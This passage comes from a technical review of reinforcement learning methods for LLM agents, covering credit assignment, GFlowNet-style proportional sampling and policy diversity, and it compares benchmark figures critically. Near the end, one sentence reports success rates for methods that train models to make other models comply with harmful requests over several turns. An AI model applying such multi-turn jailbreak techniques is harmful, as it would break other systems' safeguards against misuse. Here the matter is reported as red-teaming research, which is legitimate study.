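because the advantages in a group add up to zero. The update can still change the reasoning the agent writes before the action, but it has no information about any other action.

Such cases become common as a policy narrows. If an agent chooses one of two actions with probability q, all eight attempts choose the same action with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. This is 0.8% when q is 50%, 43% when q is 90% and 92% when q is 99%. The same formula gives the chance that all eight rewards are equal when the success rate is q. Collapse therefore removes the data used for credit assignment, and according to *RAGEN-2*, noise and regularisation then dominate the updates.

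Training records from GiGPO are consistent with this. Feng, Xue and colleagues tracked the number of actions in each state's group as the 1.5B model learned ALFWorld. At iteration 10, more than 20% of the groups had ten or more members, partly because the agent kept returning to the same places. By iteration 140, most groups had six to eight members. Each task had eight attempts, so this suggests that nearly all of them were passing through the same states. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a coherent, robust policy. That is reasonable given a success rate above 80%, but we would also expect this pattern from an agent that had settled on one route. They did not track group sizes for GRPO, so we cannot tell from these records whether step-level credit sped up the convergence.

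Too much variety is also a problem for GiGPO, because if every attempt visits different states, each group has one member and no step-level advantage. GiGPO works best when attempts reach the same state and then act differently. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxMO, which relaxes the need for exact matches by comparing each return with a weighted average over all the attempts, giving more weight to states with more similar text. ProxMO also adjusts trajectory-level advantages for task difficulty. It reached 90.6% on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, compared with 85.2% for GiGPO and 70.3% for GRPO.

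The weighted average only partly solves the problem, because it includes the attempt itself. Weights are proportional to exp(similarity / 0.1), and the attempt's text similarity to itself is 1, the maximum. If the other seven states each have a similarity of 0.5, about 95% of the weight falls on the attempt's own return, and the step-level advantage is almost zero.

### Scoring individual turns

Some tasks allow a program to score intermediate steps. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions in two turns, a search followed by an answer. The search turn earned rewards for a working tool call and for results that contained the answer. Their method, MT-GRPO, normalises the rewards for each turn separately. With two turns, the advantages are

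A(search) = A_search + α·A_answer

A(answer) = A_answer

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the final result counts towards the search. A good search followed by a wrong answer can therefore still earn credit. MT-GRPO answered 50.1% of validation questions exactly right, compared with 33.5% when GRPO added the same rewards into one score per attempt. With a reward only for the final answer, the agent stopped using the search tool and scored zero.

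MT-GRPO has to sample several actions from every situation it reaches, so the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. With eight samples per turn and five turns, it would need 4,096 attempts per question. Wei and colleagues therefore also tested PPO with turn-level scores from a language model judge, which avoids the branching. This version averaged 44.7% across seven question sets, compared with 43.2% for PPO with only a final reward. When they trained on each turn as a separate example, accuracy fell to 29.3%. The agent earned high scores for individual turns but often gave wrong final answers.

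Turn-level rewards also reflect the designer's view of a good step. If a rule rewards only searches that return the full answer, a search that returns half of it gets no reward, even if a second search finds the rest. Such a rule can suppress a workable strategy that the designer did not anticipate.

### Judging actions in hindsight

Another approach asks how likely an action would have been if the agent had known the outcome in advance. In theory, an action's credit should depend on the ratio

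ρ = (probability of the action, given the successful outcome) / (its original probability)

An action that becomes more likely once the outcome is known probably contributed to it. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure this change with ρ, the action's probability given the outcome divided by its original probability. They estimate the first probability by adding the successful outcome to the prompt and having the same model score the action again. They then multiply each action's discounted return by ρ, normalise the result and add it to the GRPO advantage. With Qwen2.5-7B, success rose from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop.

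Their estimate of ρ may favour actions that are already common, because it divides each action's hindsight probability by the average for all actions in the attempt rather than by that action's original probability. Suppose one action has a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while another rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The correct ratios are 1 and 3, so the second action deserves more credit. Dividing by the average of 0.6 gives 1.5 and 0.5, which reverses the order. The method ignores negative hindsight scores in successful attempts, so the rarer action keeps its trajectory-level credit, but only the common action gets a bonus, which tends to lower entropy.

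### Trying several continuations

If an environment can return to an earlier state, the agent can try several continuations of the same opening, so the opening's credit depends less on luck. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, sample eight short openings per task and group those with the same sequence of actions. They then sample two continuations from the end of each distinct opening. An opening's advantage is the success rate of its continuations minus the average over all eight openings. They compare each continuation only with the other one from the same point.

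Suppose five openings lead to point A, two to B and one to C. Two continuations are run from each point, and both succeed from A and C, but only one succeeds from B. The average success rate across the openings is (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 8 = 0.875, so each opening to A or C gets a credit of +0.125 and each opening to B gets −0.375. Although the rare opening to C gets as much credit as each opening to A, A still gets five times as much reinforcement in total, so the method does not remove the feedback loop that favours common strategies.

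Training begins near the end of known successful attempts, moves the starting point towards the beginning, and then lets the agent explore from there with longer openings. With the 7B model, the full method reached 96.1% on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop. Much of the gain may come from this schedule. On WebShop with the 1.5B model, the schedule alone reached 74.7%, against a published 56.8% for GRPO, and adding the paired advantages raised it to 80.2%.

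Branching can also create comparisons that a narrow policy no longer supplies. Yu, Mu and Zhang (2026), in *TSBPO*, look for states from which every attempt so far has ended the same way, and sample at least four new continuations from the most promising ones. If each continuation has a probability q of ending differently, k of them produce a contrast with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.2 and k = 4, this is 59%. Their 1.5B agent succeeded in 81.1% of WebShop attempts, or 75.9% when trained without a step-level term like GiGPO's. Each figure comes from a single training run. The agent learned from a stronger model's successful attempts before reinforcement learning, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of agents that did not.

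Branching also provides no signal when every continuation fails. Du and colleagues reduce this risk by starting near known solutions, but this requires successful examples and an environment that can restart from intermediate states.

### Joining attempts into a graph

*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines information from different attempts at a task without running new ones. It merges matching states from all the attempts into a graph whose links are the observed actions. A state's value is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps in the shortest path from that state to a success. The value is zero if no path exists. An action's reward is the value of the state it leads to minus the value of the state it was taken from. The method compares the rewards of actions taken from the same state, as GiGPO does, and adds the trajectory-level advantage.

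In a worked example comparing GiGPO with RewardFlow, one attempt moves directly from A to C, then makes a mistake and fails, while another goes from A to B to C and succeeds. GiGPO gives the direct move a return of zero because that attempt failed, and gives the detour through B a return of 0.81. RewardFlow instead scores each move using distances from success in the graph. C is one step from success, and A and B are each two steps away, so with γ = 0.9 the direct move scores 0.9 − 0.81 = +0.09 and the move to B scores zero. After subtracting the average, GiGPO penalises the direct move by 0.405 and RewardFlow reinforces it by 0.045. RewardFlow can therefore preserve a good opening move that has so far appeared only in a failed attempt.

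On ALFWorld with a 3B model, RewardFlow succeeded 75.5% of the time and GiGPO 64.6%. Part of the difference came from cleaning up the states and removing invalid actions. In a longer training run, these two steps alone raised GiGPO's success rate from 75.2% to 78.6%, while RewardFlow reached 82.8%. Using action-level credit without the trajectory-level advantage reduced success to 7.0%.

Deriving rewards from observed successes also avoids relying on a learned scorer. If the scorer is poor, finer credit can entrench behaviour that does not work. When Feng, Han and colleagues used an existing scoring model to train a WebShop agent, the average score rose from 0.19 to 0.91 while the success rate fell from 3.9% to 0.6%.

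### Does finer credit keep more strategies?

More precise credit should reduce the number of strategies that disappear through bad luck. But it can also favour the shortest of several successful strategies, even when the differences are small. Suppose eight successful attempts pass through the same state, and from there four finish on the fifth action and four on the sixth. GRPO makes no reward-driven update because all eight earn the same reward. In GiGPO with γ = 0.95, the discounted returns are 0.81 and 0.77. Dividing by their standard deviation produces advantages of +1 and −1, as large as those for success and failure when half the attempts fail. Without that division (F = 1), the advantages are only +0.02 and −0.02.

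RewardFlow also favours the shorter route, because it measures distance to success. Tan and colleagues found that hindsight credit shortened the average WebShop attempt from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. Some of the steps removed were probably unnecessary, but a method that favours short attempts will also tend to drop longer strategies that work. None of these methods corrects for how common a strategy is, unlike trajectory balance, which is designed to make each trajectory's probability proportional to its reward.

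Direct evidence is scarce. The papers on GiGPO, ProxMO, MT-GRPO, hindsight credit, TSBPO and RewardFlow report success rates, accuracy or task scores for their trained agents, but none counts how many successful strategies remain after training.

The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who trained a 7B model on ALFWorld with their branching method and with GRPO, from the same checkpoint, and counted the distinct openings in each training step. The counts were almost equal at first, but by the end the branching method produced 93.8 and GRPO 70.0, or about 5.9 and 4.4 for each of the 16 tasks in a step. The branching method had 68.0 openings from which every sampled continuation succeeded, and GRPO had 55.5. This second measure was stricter for the branching method, which needed two successes from each opening, while a GRPO opening that appeared only once needed one.

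These figures support the view that better credit can preserve variety, but they cover only openings rather than whole strategies, and a pointless detour counts as a new opening. The result also depends on the stage of training. On WebShop, the average number of distinct openings per task fell from 4.08 to 2.21 while the agent practised from known solutions. It rose to 6.68 when the agent began exploring from the start, then fell to 4.92. Finer credit did not prevent narrowing in the first stage, and the later recovery coincided with a change in where the agent practised.

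### Results in unfamiliar rooms

Most of the ALFWorld results above come from rooms like those used in training or from rooms of an unspecified type. Feng, Han and colleagues also tested their agents in new rooms with different layouts and furniture. The table gives percentage success rates in familiar and new rooms.

| Model | GRPO: familiar / new | GiGPO: familiar / new | RewardFlow: familiar / new |
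|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.5 / 34.6 | 50.8 / 46.9 | 62.8 / 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2 / 45.8 | 64.6 / 52.9 | 75.5 / 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 / 66.4 | 80.7 / 72.4 | 84.6 / 80.5 |

The scores for GRPO and GiGPO are lower than in the original GiGPO paper, partly because agents had at most 25 actions per attempt instead of 50. RewardFlow did best in new rooms at every model size, but its lead over GiGPO ranged from 19 points in the smallest model to less than 3 in the 3B model. The results come from repeated tests of one trained model per method, so they do not measure how much scores vary between training runs. Step-level credit was not essential for a high score. With the 7B model, RLOO, which gives each attempt a single advantage, reached 77.6% in new rooms, ahead of GiGPO.

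TSBPO's agent succeeded in 97.8% of attempts on ALFWorld's familiar tasks and 96.6% on its unseen ones. Yu, Mu and Zhang did not train a GRPO agent from the same starting point, so the small drop cannot be attributed to branching. Wei and colleagues tested their PPO question-answering agents on five question sets not used in training. On all five, agents trained with turn-level rewards were 0.3 to 4.2 percentage points more accurate than those trained with only a final reward.

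## Can a model be trained to sample strategies in proportion to reward?

More precise credit assignment changes how an algorithm pursues expected reward, but it does not specify how often a policy should use each of several good strategies. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, start from an explicit answer to that question. They build objects such as molecules or texts one step at a time, and training aims to make each finished object x appear with probability

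p(x) = R(x) / Z

The model should sample each object x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the object's positive reward and Z is the total reward of all possible objects. An object with a reward of 3 should appear three times as often as one with a reward of 1, and objects with equal rewards should appear equally often.

### The trajectory balance loss

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, make Z a number that the model learns. Multiplying the target by Z and taking logarithms gives log Z + log p(x) = log R(x). Their loss is the squared difference between the two sides:

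L(x) = ( log Z + log p(x) − log R(x) )²

If the loss is zero for every text, then p(x) = R(x)/Z. Because the probabilities add up to 1, Z equals the total reward.

Suppose there are only two possible texts, with rewards 3 and 1, and the policy generates each with probability 0.5. With Z = 4, the expression in brackets is log(4 × 0.5 / 3) ≈ −0.41 for the better text and log(4 × 0.5 / 1) ≈ +0.69 for the other. Training raises the probability of the better text and lowers that of the other until they reach 0.75 and 0.25. Training to maximise expected reward would keep pushing them towards 1 and 0.

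This version of the loss works for text because only one sequence of tokens produces a given text. A molecule can be assembled in many different orders, so the general loss has an extra term that divides the molecule's reward among those orders.

Earlier GFlowNet losses compared each intermediate state with its neighbours, so information about the final reward spread backwards slowly. Trajectory balance applies the final reward to the whole sequence at once, which is why Whitammer and colleagues describe it as better credit assignment. This is faster than the earlier losses but no more precise than GRPO's method, because every token in a text receives the same error signal, whether or not that token helped.

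### What proportional sampling costs

A policy that samples in proportion to reward sometimes produces mediocre results. If ten outcomes have a reward of 1 and a thousand have a reward of 0.1, the total reward is 10 + 100 = 110, and the best ten outcomes together get only 10/110 ≈ 9% of the probability. Cubing the rewards reduces 0.1 to 0.001, so the total becomes 10 + 1 = 11 and the best ten get 91%. This brings the target distribution closer to ordinary reward maximisation while keeping the best ten equally likely.

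The problem is far worse for text because wrong texts outnumber correct ones by so much. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, most of them nonsense. Even if a correct text earned three million times the reward of a wrong one, a model sampling in proportion to reward would almost always produce nonsense. Applications to language models usually avoid this by including the reference model's probability in the target.

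### The same target as a KL penalty

Let r(x) be the task reward and choose

R(x) = π_ref(x) · exp( r(x)/β )

The trajectory balance loss for a policy π is then

( log Z + log π(x) − log π_ref(x) − r(x)/β )²

It is zero when π(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. This is also the policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty of strength β, so equally rewarded strategies again keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model.

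The average training step is the same too, provided that the policy generates its own samples. Let δ be the expression inside the square. The average gradient of the loss is 2E[δ ∇log π]. Since the average of ∇log π is zero, log Z drops out and leaves

2E[ (log π − log π_ref − r/β) ∇log π ] = −(2/β) ∇J_β

where J_β is expected reward minus the KL penalty. Lowering the loss therefore moves the policy in the same direction as raising J_β. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, present the general version of this result. They also trained a model to match a sharpened version of its own distribution, once with trajectory balance and once with KL-regularised reinforcement learning. In both cases its responses quickly became very short.

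The practical differences are in the temperature β, the training data and the optimisation. The best policy has zero loss on any text, whatever its source, so trajectory balance can also learn from old attempts or another policy's attempts. The data still have to cover alternative strategies. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) describes how a GFlowNet that explores by occasionally acting at random can oversample a region it already models well and misrepresent other high-reward regions.

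### Flow of Reasoning

*Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied trajectory balance to whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. In Blocksworld, for example, Llama-3-8B chooses an action such as picking up the blue block, and a language model predicts the new arrangement. Different sequences of actions can lead to the same arrangement, so the loss includes the term that divides reward among routes.

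The method calculates a value for Z from each trajectory instead of learning Z. In the two-text example, the values of log Z are log(3/0.5) ≈ 1.79 and log(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69. Training reduces the variance of these values, and at the target probabilities both equal log 4 ≈ 1.39. To find more solutions, the method also replays successful attempts and uses random actions to rebuild the later part of the best attempt in each batch.

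Yu and colleagues tested Flow of Reasoning on six tasks, including Blocksworld, Rubik's Cube and an arithmetic game similar to Countdown, some with only about 15 training examples. They report improvements of 20% to 85% over alternatives including PPO and supervised fine-tuning. They measured diversity by counting the different correct solutions to problems with at least one success. In one arithmetic problem, supervised fine-tuning found a single solution in 20 attempts, while Flow of Reasoning found three more. They counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so their accuracy figures do not show how reliable a single attempt is.

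### FlowRL and GFlowRL

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extended trajectory balance to responses of up to 8,000 tokens. A small network estimates log Z from the prompt. FlowRL divides the log-probabilities by response length and multiplies the normalised reward by 15. It also reweights responses to correct for changes in the policy since they were sampled.

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed the network that estimates Z. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5 models, and results on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. All figures are percentages.

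| Training | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | Code, average accuracy | Code, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 52.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 56.3 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | – | 38.6 | 58.1 |

The comparison with GRPO may overstate the newer methods' advantage. In these experiments, GRPO raised the 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 only from 54% to 57%, while FlowRL reached 67%. In the entropy study by Yu, Li and Wu, GRPO brought a Qwen2.5 model of the same size to 72%, although the training data and test settings differed. The two papers comparing the newer methods with GRPO give the same figures for PPO, GRPO and FlowRL, so the later paper is not an independent check of those results.

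It is also unclear whether the gains come from a softer target. For responses of equal length L, dividing the log-probabilities by L and multiplying the reward by 15 gives the same best policy as a KL penalty of strength 1/(15L). For 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.00007, much weaker than the common setting of 0.001. Details of the optimisation affected performance more than the choice between FlowRL and GRPO did. Removing the correction for changes in the policy lowered FlowRL's average from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's.

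Liu and colleagues found that the learned Z contributed almost nothing. Replacing it with random noise gave an average of 36.2%, slightly higher than with the learned Z. This is because, as calculated above, log Z drops out of the gradient on average if it does not depend on the sampled response. But a badly estimated Z can make individual updates erratic. In one FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps.

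GFlowRL replaces the network with the average value of log Z implied by the group of rollouts. Leaving aside length normalisation and clipping, the push on rollout i is proportional to

b(rᵢ − r̄) − (kᵢ − k̄)

where b is the reward multiplier, kᵢ is log(π/π_ref) for the rollout, and the bars mark group averages. The first part is GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation, and the second acts as a KL penalty. GFlowRL is therefore close to GRPO with a KL penalty built into the reward. Its treatment of extreme errors also matters, since accuracy fell by 3.9 points when Liu and colleagues stopped clipping them.

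The evidence on diversity comes from language model judges. Liu and colleagues report diversity scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, of 1.2 for both GRPO and PPO, 2.6 for FlowRL and 3.9 for GFlowRL. These differences are large, but they do not necessarily reflect the range of successful strategies. Zhu and colleagues had a judge rate all of each model's responses to AIME problems, and at least three quarters of FlowRL's were wrong, so a varied set of mistakes could score well.

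### Matching rewards within a group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that FlowRL remains prone to collapse because it minimises the reverse KL divergence from its target. Their method, DMPO, is meant to approximate the forward KL divergence instead. It gives rollout i in a group the target share

exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

where α is a temperature. It then computes the policy's own shares from the average log-probability per token of each rollout. A penalty on the squared difference between the two sets of shares is added to GRPO's loss.

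Successful rollouts in the same group have equal target shares, so DMPO pushes their average token log-probabilities together. It does not directly protect strategies missing from the group. A true forward KL divergence would penalise losing those strategies, but computing it requires samples from the target distribution, which are unavailable. Averaging over tokens also hides large differences between the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose two correct answers have 200 tokens each and average log-probabilities of −0.10 and −0.15. The policy is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely to write the first, but DMPO computes shares of 51% and 49%, close to the target of 50% each.

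Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimisation problems such as finding short routes, where many answers are valid but few are nearly optimal. On text problems, its solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of a specialised solver's, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On visual versions, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%. Mathematics scores improved by 2.0%. Better solutions suggest better exploration, but solution quality does not measure how many different solutions a model finds for one problem.

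### Dividing reward by frequency

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose for the feedback loop in policy gradient, inverse probability scaling, works on outcomes instead of individual texts. It divides the reward of outcome i by the outcome's current probability pᵢ. In the softmax model, the logit then changes at the rate

rᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ rₖ

The logits stop changing when pᵢ = rᵢ / Σₖ rₖ, so the policy settles on probabilities proportional to reward. For the policy that uses A with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.20, and fails half the time, the logits of A, B and failure now change at rates of +0.4, +0.6 and −1. B's probability catches up with A's, and both approach 50%.

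IPS-GRPO estimates pᵢ from the group. If five of eight rollouts produce A, one produces B and two fail, the scaled rewards are 1/(5/8) = 1.6 for A, 1/(1/8) = 8 for B and 0 for failure. The group average is 2, so the A rollouts get a negative advantage even though they are correct. Classifying rollouts by outcome prevents a strategy from being favoured merely because it has many wordings, but it requires a rule for deciding which outcomes are the same. A rare outcome is also boosted less than the formula suggests, because the method cannot reward it in the many groups where it is absent.

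HypoSpace is a set of reasoning tasks with a complete list of valid answers to each problem. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B on three of these tasks and measured the percentage of the valid answers that the model found.

| Training | Causal graphs | Block structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

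The gains are large but depend on the settings. On causal graphs, IPS-GRPO's results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and scaling limit. The table gives the best result.

The method also helped a model that designs drug molecules. With 10,000 evaluations, the model found 7,371 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for the established method REINVENT. Above 0.85, it found 1,580, compared with 418 for REINVENT.

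### Does FlowRL collapse?

Sinha and colleagues also compared the methods on a grid with four equally rewarded peaks, one near each corner. GRPO and FlowRL each concentrated on a single peak, while IPS-GRPO reached all four. The distance from the target distribution was 0.003 for IPS-GRPO and 0.028 for both GRPO and FlowRL. On a four-dimensional grid, it was 0.00037 for IPS-GRPO and 0.00052 for the other two.

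Complete collapse could explain why two different algorithms have identical errors, which would otherwise look suspicious. Because the peaks have equal rewards, a policy that always ends on one peak has the same error whichever peak it is. If the grid has eight squares on each side and the error is an average over squares, that error is 0.028, which matches the reported figure. The reported four-dimensional error is too large to fit these assumptions, under which it could be at most 0.00049. Sinha and colleagues don't state the size of the grid or the settings they used for FlowRL on it.

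FlowRL's loss is also a poor fit for a grid, because many routes lead to the same square and the loss lacks the GFlowNet term that divides reward among them. The agent starts in one corner and moves one square at a time along either axis. On an eight-by-eight grid, there would be 2 routes to the nearest peak, 7 to each of the next two and 924 to the farthest. If FlowRL's target gave every route to a peak equal probability, the farthest peak would get 98% of the probability shared by the four. If the target included a reference policy that chose at random among the two moves and stopping, short routes would dominate, and the nearest peak would get 96%. The collapse on the grid may therefore come from using a loss designed for text on a problem it does not suit.

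Liu and colleagues found the opposite failure when they trained FlowRL to match a mixture of three separate peaks. After 500 steps, its samples were spread almost uniformly instead of gathering around the peaks. FlowRL can evidently sample too narrowly or too broadly, depending on the task and settings.

The HypoSpace results are harder to dismiss because they come from using FlowRL to generate text. But FlowRL's target keeps the reference model's odds among valid answers, while IPS-GRPO aims for equal odds. If Gemma already produced a few valid answers far more often than the others, it would still do so after perfect FlowRL training. The comparison leaves out Gemma before fine-tuning, so it does not show how much variety FlowRL removed.

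### Treating correct and incorrect answers differently

An entropy bonus spreads probability over wrong answers as well as correct ones. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, encourage variety only among correct answers. They subtract γ log π from the advantage of a correct answer, which gives unlikely answers a larger bonus. They add a similar term to the advantage of a wrong answer, which penalises unlikely mistakes more.

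Their theory uses the reference model's probability in this bonus and adds a KL penalty of strength β. Under the best policy, the odds between two correct answers are the reference model's odds raised to the power 1 − γ/β. If γ is half of β, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. If γ = β, the two answers become equally likely, as in MARA.

Gai and colleagues attribute diversity collapse to two biases. The first is selection bias, where training is more likely to sample, and so reward, correct answers that were already common. The second is reinforcement bias, where common correct answers gain more probability than rare ones. In their formula, however, each gain is proportional to the answer's starting probability, so reinforcement bias leaves the odds between correct answers unchanged.

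On mathematics tests, differential smoothing beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points on pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points on pass@64. In a comparison with the base model, GRPO gained 9.5 points on pass@1 but lost 3.8 on pass@8192, while differential smoothing gained 12.7 points on pass@1 and 1.6 on pass@8192. Differential smoothing also improved results on Countdown at every number of attempts.

Gai and colleagues suggest that the usefulness of an ordinary entropy bonus depends on how many correct solutions a task has. They counted distinct correct solutions on four tasks and measured how the bonus affected pass@8.

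| Task | Average number of solutions | Effect of entropy bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern may explain why conclusions about entropy bonuses differ between papers. Differential smoothing is more selective, but like MARA it works on individual texts rather than strategies.

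### Uncertainty about the reward

A mixed policy can also be the best response when nobody knows exactly which reward applies. A user may ask for an explanation without saying whether it should be brief or detailed, and several judges may disagree about an answer. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, represent this uncertainty by a set of possible reward functions, each with a probability. Their objective, ROSA, samples n answers and averages the best score over those functions:

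E_R[ max( R(y₁), …, R(yₙ) ) ]

Suppose answer A is right under one reward function, B is right under another, and each function has probability 1/2. If the policy gives A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected score with two attempts is

½[1 − (1 − p)²] + ½[1 − p²] = ½ + p − p²

With two attempts, the expected score is 0.5 if the policy always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 0.75 at p = 1/2. With one attempt, the score is 0.5 for every p. Mixing answers is best only because the reward is uncertain and the policy gets several attempts. Training for pass@k with one known reward does not favour mixing.

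When one function is more likely than the other, the best mixture depends on the number of attempts. If A has probability 0.8 and the other function 0.2, the best policy gives A 80% of the time with two attempts but only about 55% with eight, because the extra attempts make it worth trying the less likely function more often.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with four reward functions, each requiring a correct answer within a different range of lengths. ROSA achieved the same overall pass@k as ordinary policy gradient and produced answers in all four ranges, whereas policy gradient mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The researchers also trained Gemma 2B using eight judges, of which six, three or one had the right answer. ROSA performed better with the unreliable judges than ordinary training and methods that penalised disagreement between judges.

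To preserve different strategies, a designer would have to give each one its own reward function, which again requires a rule for telling strategies apart. The length experiment shows that ROSA can maintain differences the designer specifies, but a long answer and a short one may use the same strategy.

### How much of this evidence involves agents?

Among the language model studies, Flow of Reasoning comes closest to testing an agent, because in Blocksworld and Rubik's Cube the model acts repeatedly on a changing state. These are small planning puzzles in which the model knows the full state, unlike household chores or web searches. GFlowRL also outperformed SEMA, a method for making other models comply with harmful requests over several turns. GFlowRL's success rate was 82.5% on one benchmark, compared with 80.1% for SEMA, and 79.5% on another, compared with 75.0%. These figures don't measure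 how varied the attacks were.

The other results come from mathematics, code, optimisation problems, reasoning puzzles, molecules and small simulated tasks such as the grid. The language model experiments on differential smoothing and reward uncertainty use single responses, and the theory of ROSA covers only a single decision.

Random events would complicate the use of trajectory balance for agents. If the same action succeeds half the time by luck, one action probability has to match two different rewards, so the loss cannot reach zero for both results. The average gradient still agrees with that of a KL penalty when the policy generates its own samples, but not in general when the policy learns from old attempts.

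With IPS-GRPO, the more basic choice is what to count as an outcome. In one grid experiment, it kept two end points about equally common but still converged on a few routes to each. In the spray-bottle task, every success ends with the bottle in the cabinet. If the algorithm counted only final states, it would treat all the successful routes as one outcome and do nothing to preserve the route through the toilet.

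## Does an agent with more strategies cope better with unfamiliar conditions?

An agent that knows several routes to the spray bottle should still have one left when something blocks its usual route. This is the main practical argument for policy diversity. If it is right, agents with more strategies will succeed more often under conditions unlike those in training.

Knowing a second route may not be enough for an agent to cope with an obstacle. Suppose two routes work equally well and an obstacle blocks one of them at random. An agent that always takes the first route and an agent that picks a route at random both succeed half the time if they don't change course at the obstacle. The agent that picks at random has a better worst case, because no single obstacle can reduce its success rate to zero. If the obstacle stays in place for five attempts, that agent succeeds at least once 97% of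 the time, while the other stays at 50%. An agent that turns back at the obstacle and takes the other route succeeds every time.

The hypothesis that diversity helps agents cope with unfamiliar conditions can mean three things. Diversity may merely correlate with success under those conditions, it may cause that success, or it may help only when the agent tries its alternatives. Comparing different agents can reveal a correlation, but showing a cause requires an experiment that changes diversity and little else. Testing whether agents use their alternatives requires observing what they do after their first strategy fails.

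### Several paths through a forest

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, use the example of a forest with several paths. Someone who remembers only the shortest path is stuck when it closes, while someone who remembers slower ones can still get through. Their method, SMERL, trains one network to act as several policies. A number z, drawn at the start of each attempt, selects the policy, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states the agent visits. The reward at each step is

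r + α·[ log q(z | s) − log p(z) ]

where q is the discriminator's probability for the correct z, p(z) is the chance of drawing it, and α sets the size of the bonus. With five equally likely policies, a state that reveals the policy with certainty earns a bonus of log 5 ≈ 1.61 before scaling, and a state that reveals nothing earns zero. The bonus applies only when the policy's return is within a margin ε of the best known return, so the agent isn't rewarded for being different but useless.

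"One Solution Is Not All You Need" (Kumar et al., 2020) tests SMERL, a method that trains an agent to solve the same task in several ways. Three simulated robots were each trained in a single unchanging environment, then tested with an obstacle in the way, a force pushing on a joint or some motors switched off. The agent tried each of its five policies once and kept the best. SMERL was at least as robust as soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards action entropy, on every robot and type of disturbance. When the disturbances were large, all the methods failed on most tests.

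The scores for one robot let us separate the effect of having several policies from the effect of choosing among them. The table compares the policy that did best when the robot was not pushed, the average of all five policies, and the best policy at each strength of push. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Force on the joint | Best policy without a push | Average of all five | Best of the five |
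|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −91 | −72 |
| 100 | −84 | −92 | −84 |
| 300 | −424 | −528 | −223 |
| 500 | −670 | −709 | −284 |
| 700 | −914 | −1,088 | −770 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,292 | −1,238 |

Choosing among the five policies at random would have been worse, on average, than always using the original favourite. Switching to the best policy helped a great deal at forces of 300 and 500, although choosing it after seeing the scores overstates the gain if the scores are noisy. The best policy at 500 had been the worst of the five without a push, so an agent that kept only its top performer would have discarded it.

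Kumar and colleagues also prove that a large enough set of near-optimal policies covers every changed environment that meets two conditions. The best policy for the changed environment must have been within ε of the best in the original one, and it must produce the same trajectories in both. A forest with one path closed and a slightly longer one open meets both conditions. A new goal usually violates the first, because a policy that reaches that goal would have received little reward in the original environment. A weakened motor can violate the second, because the same actions produce different movements.

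### What does entropy guarantee?

Rewarding entropy also encourages an agent to use several routes, without labelling them as separate policies. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study an objective that adds the entropy of the agent's action choice to the reward at every step. They consider an adversary who changes how the environment responds, within a budget ε. A change uses more of the budget the less likely it makes results that used to be likely. Their argument leads to the bound

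worst-case return ≥ T · exp( J_ent − ε )

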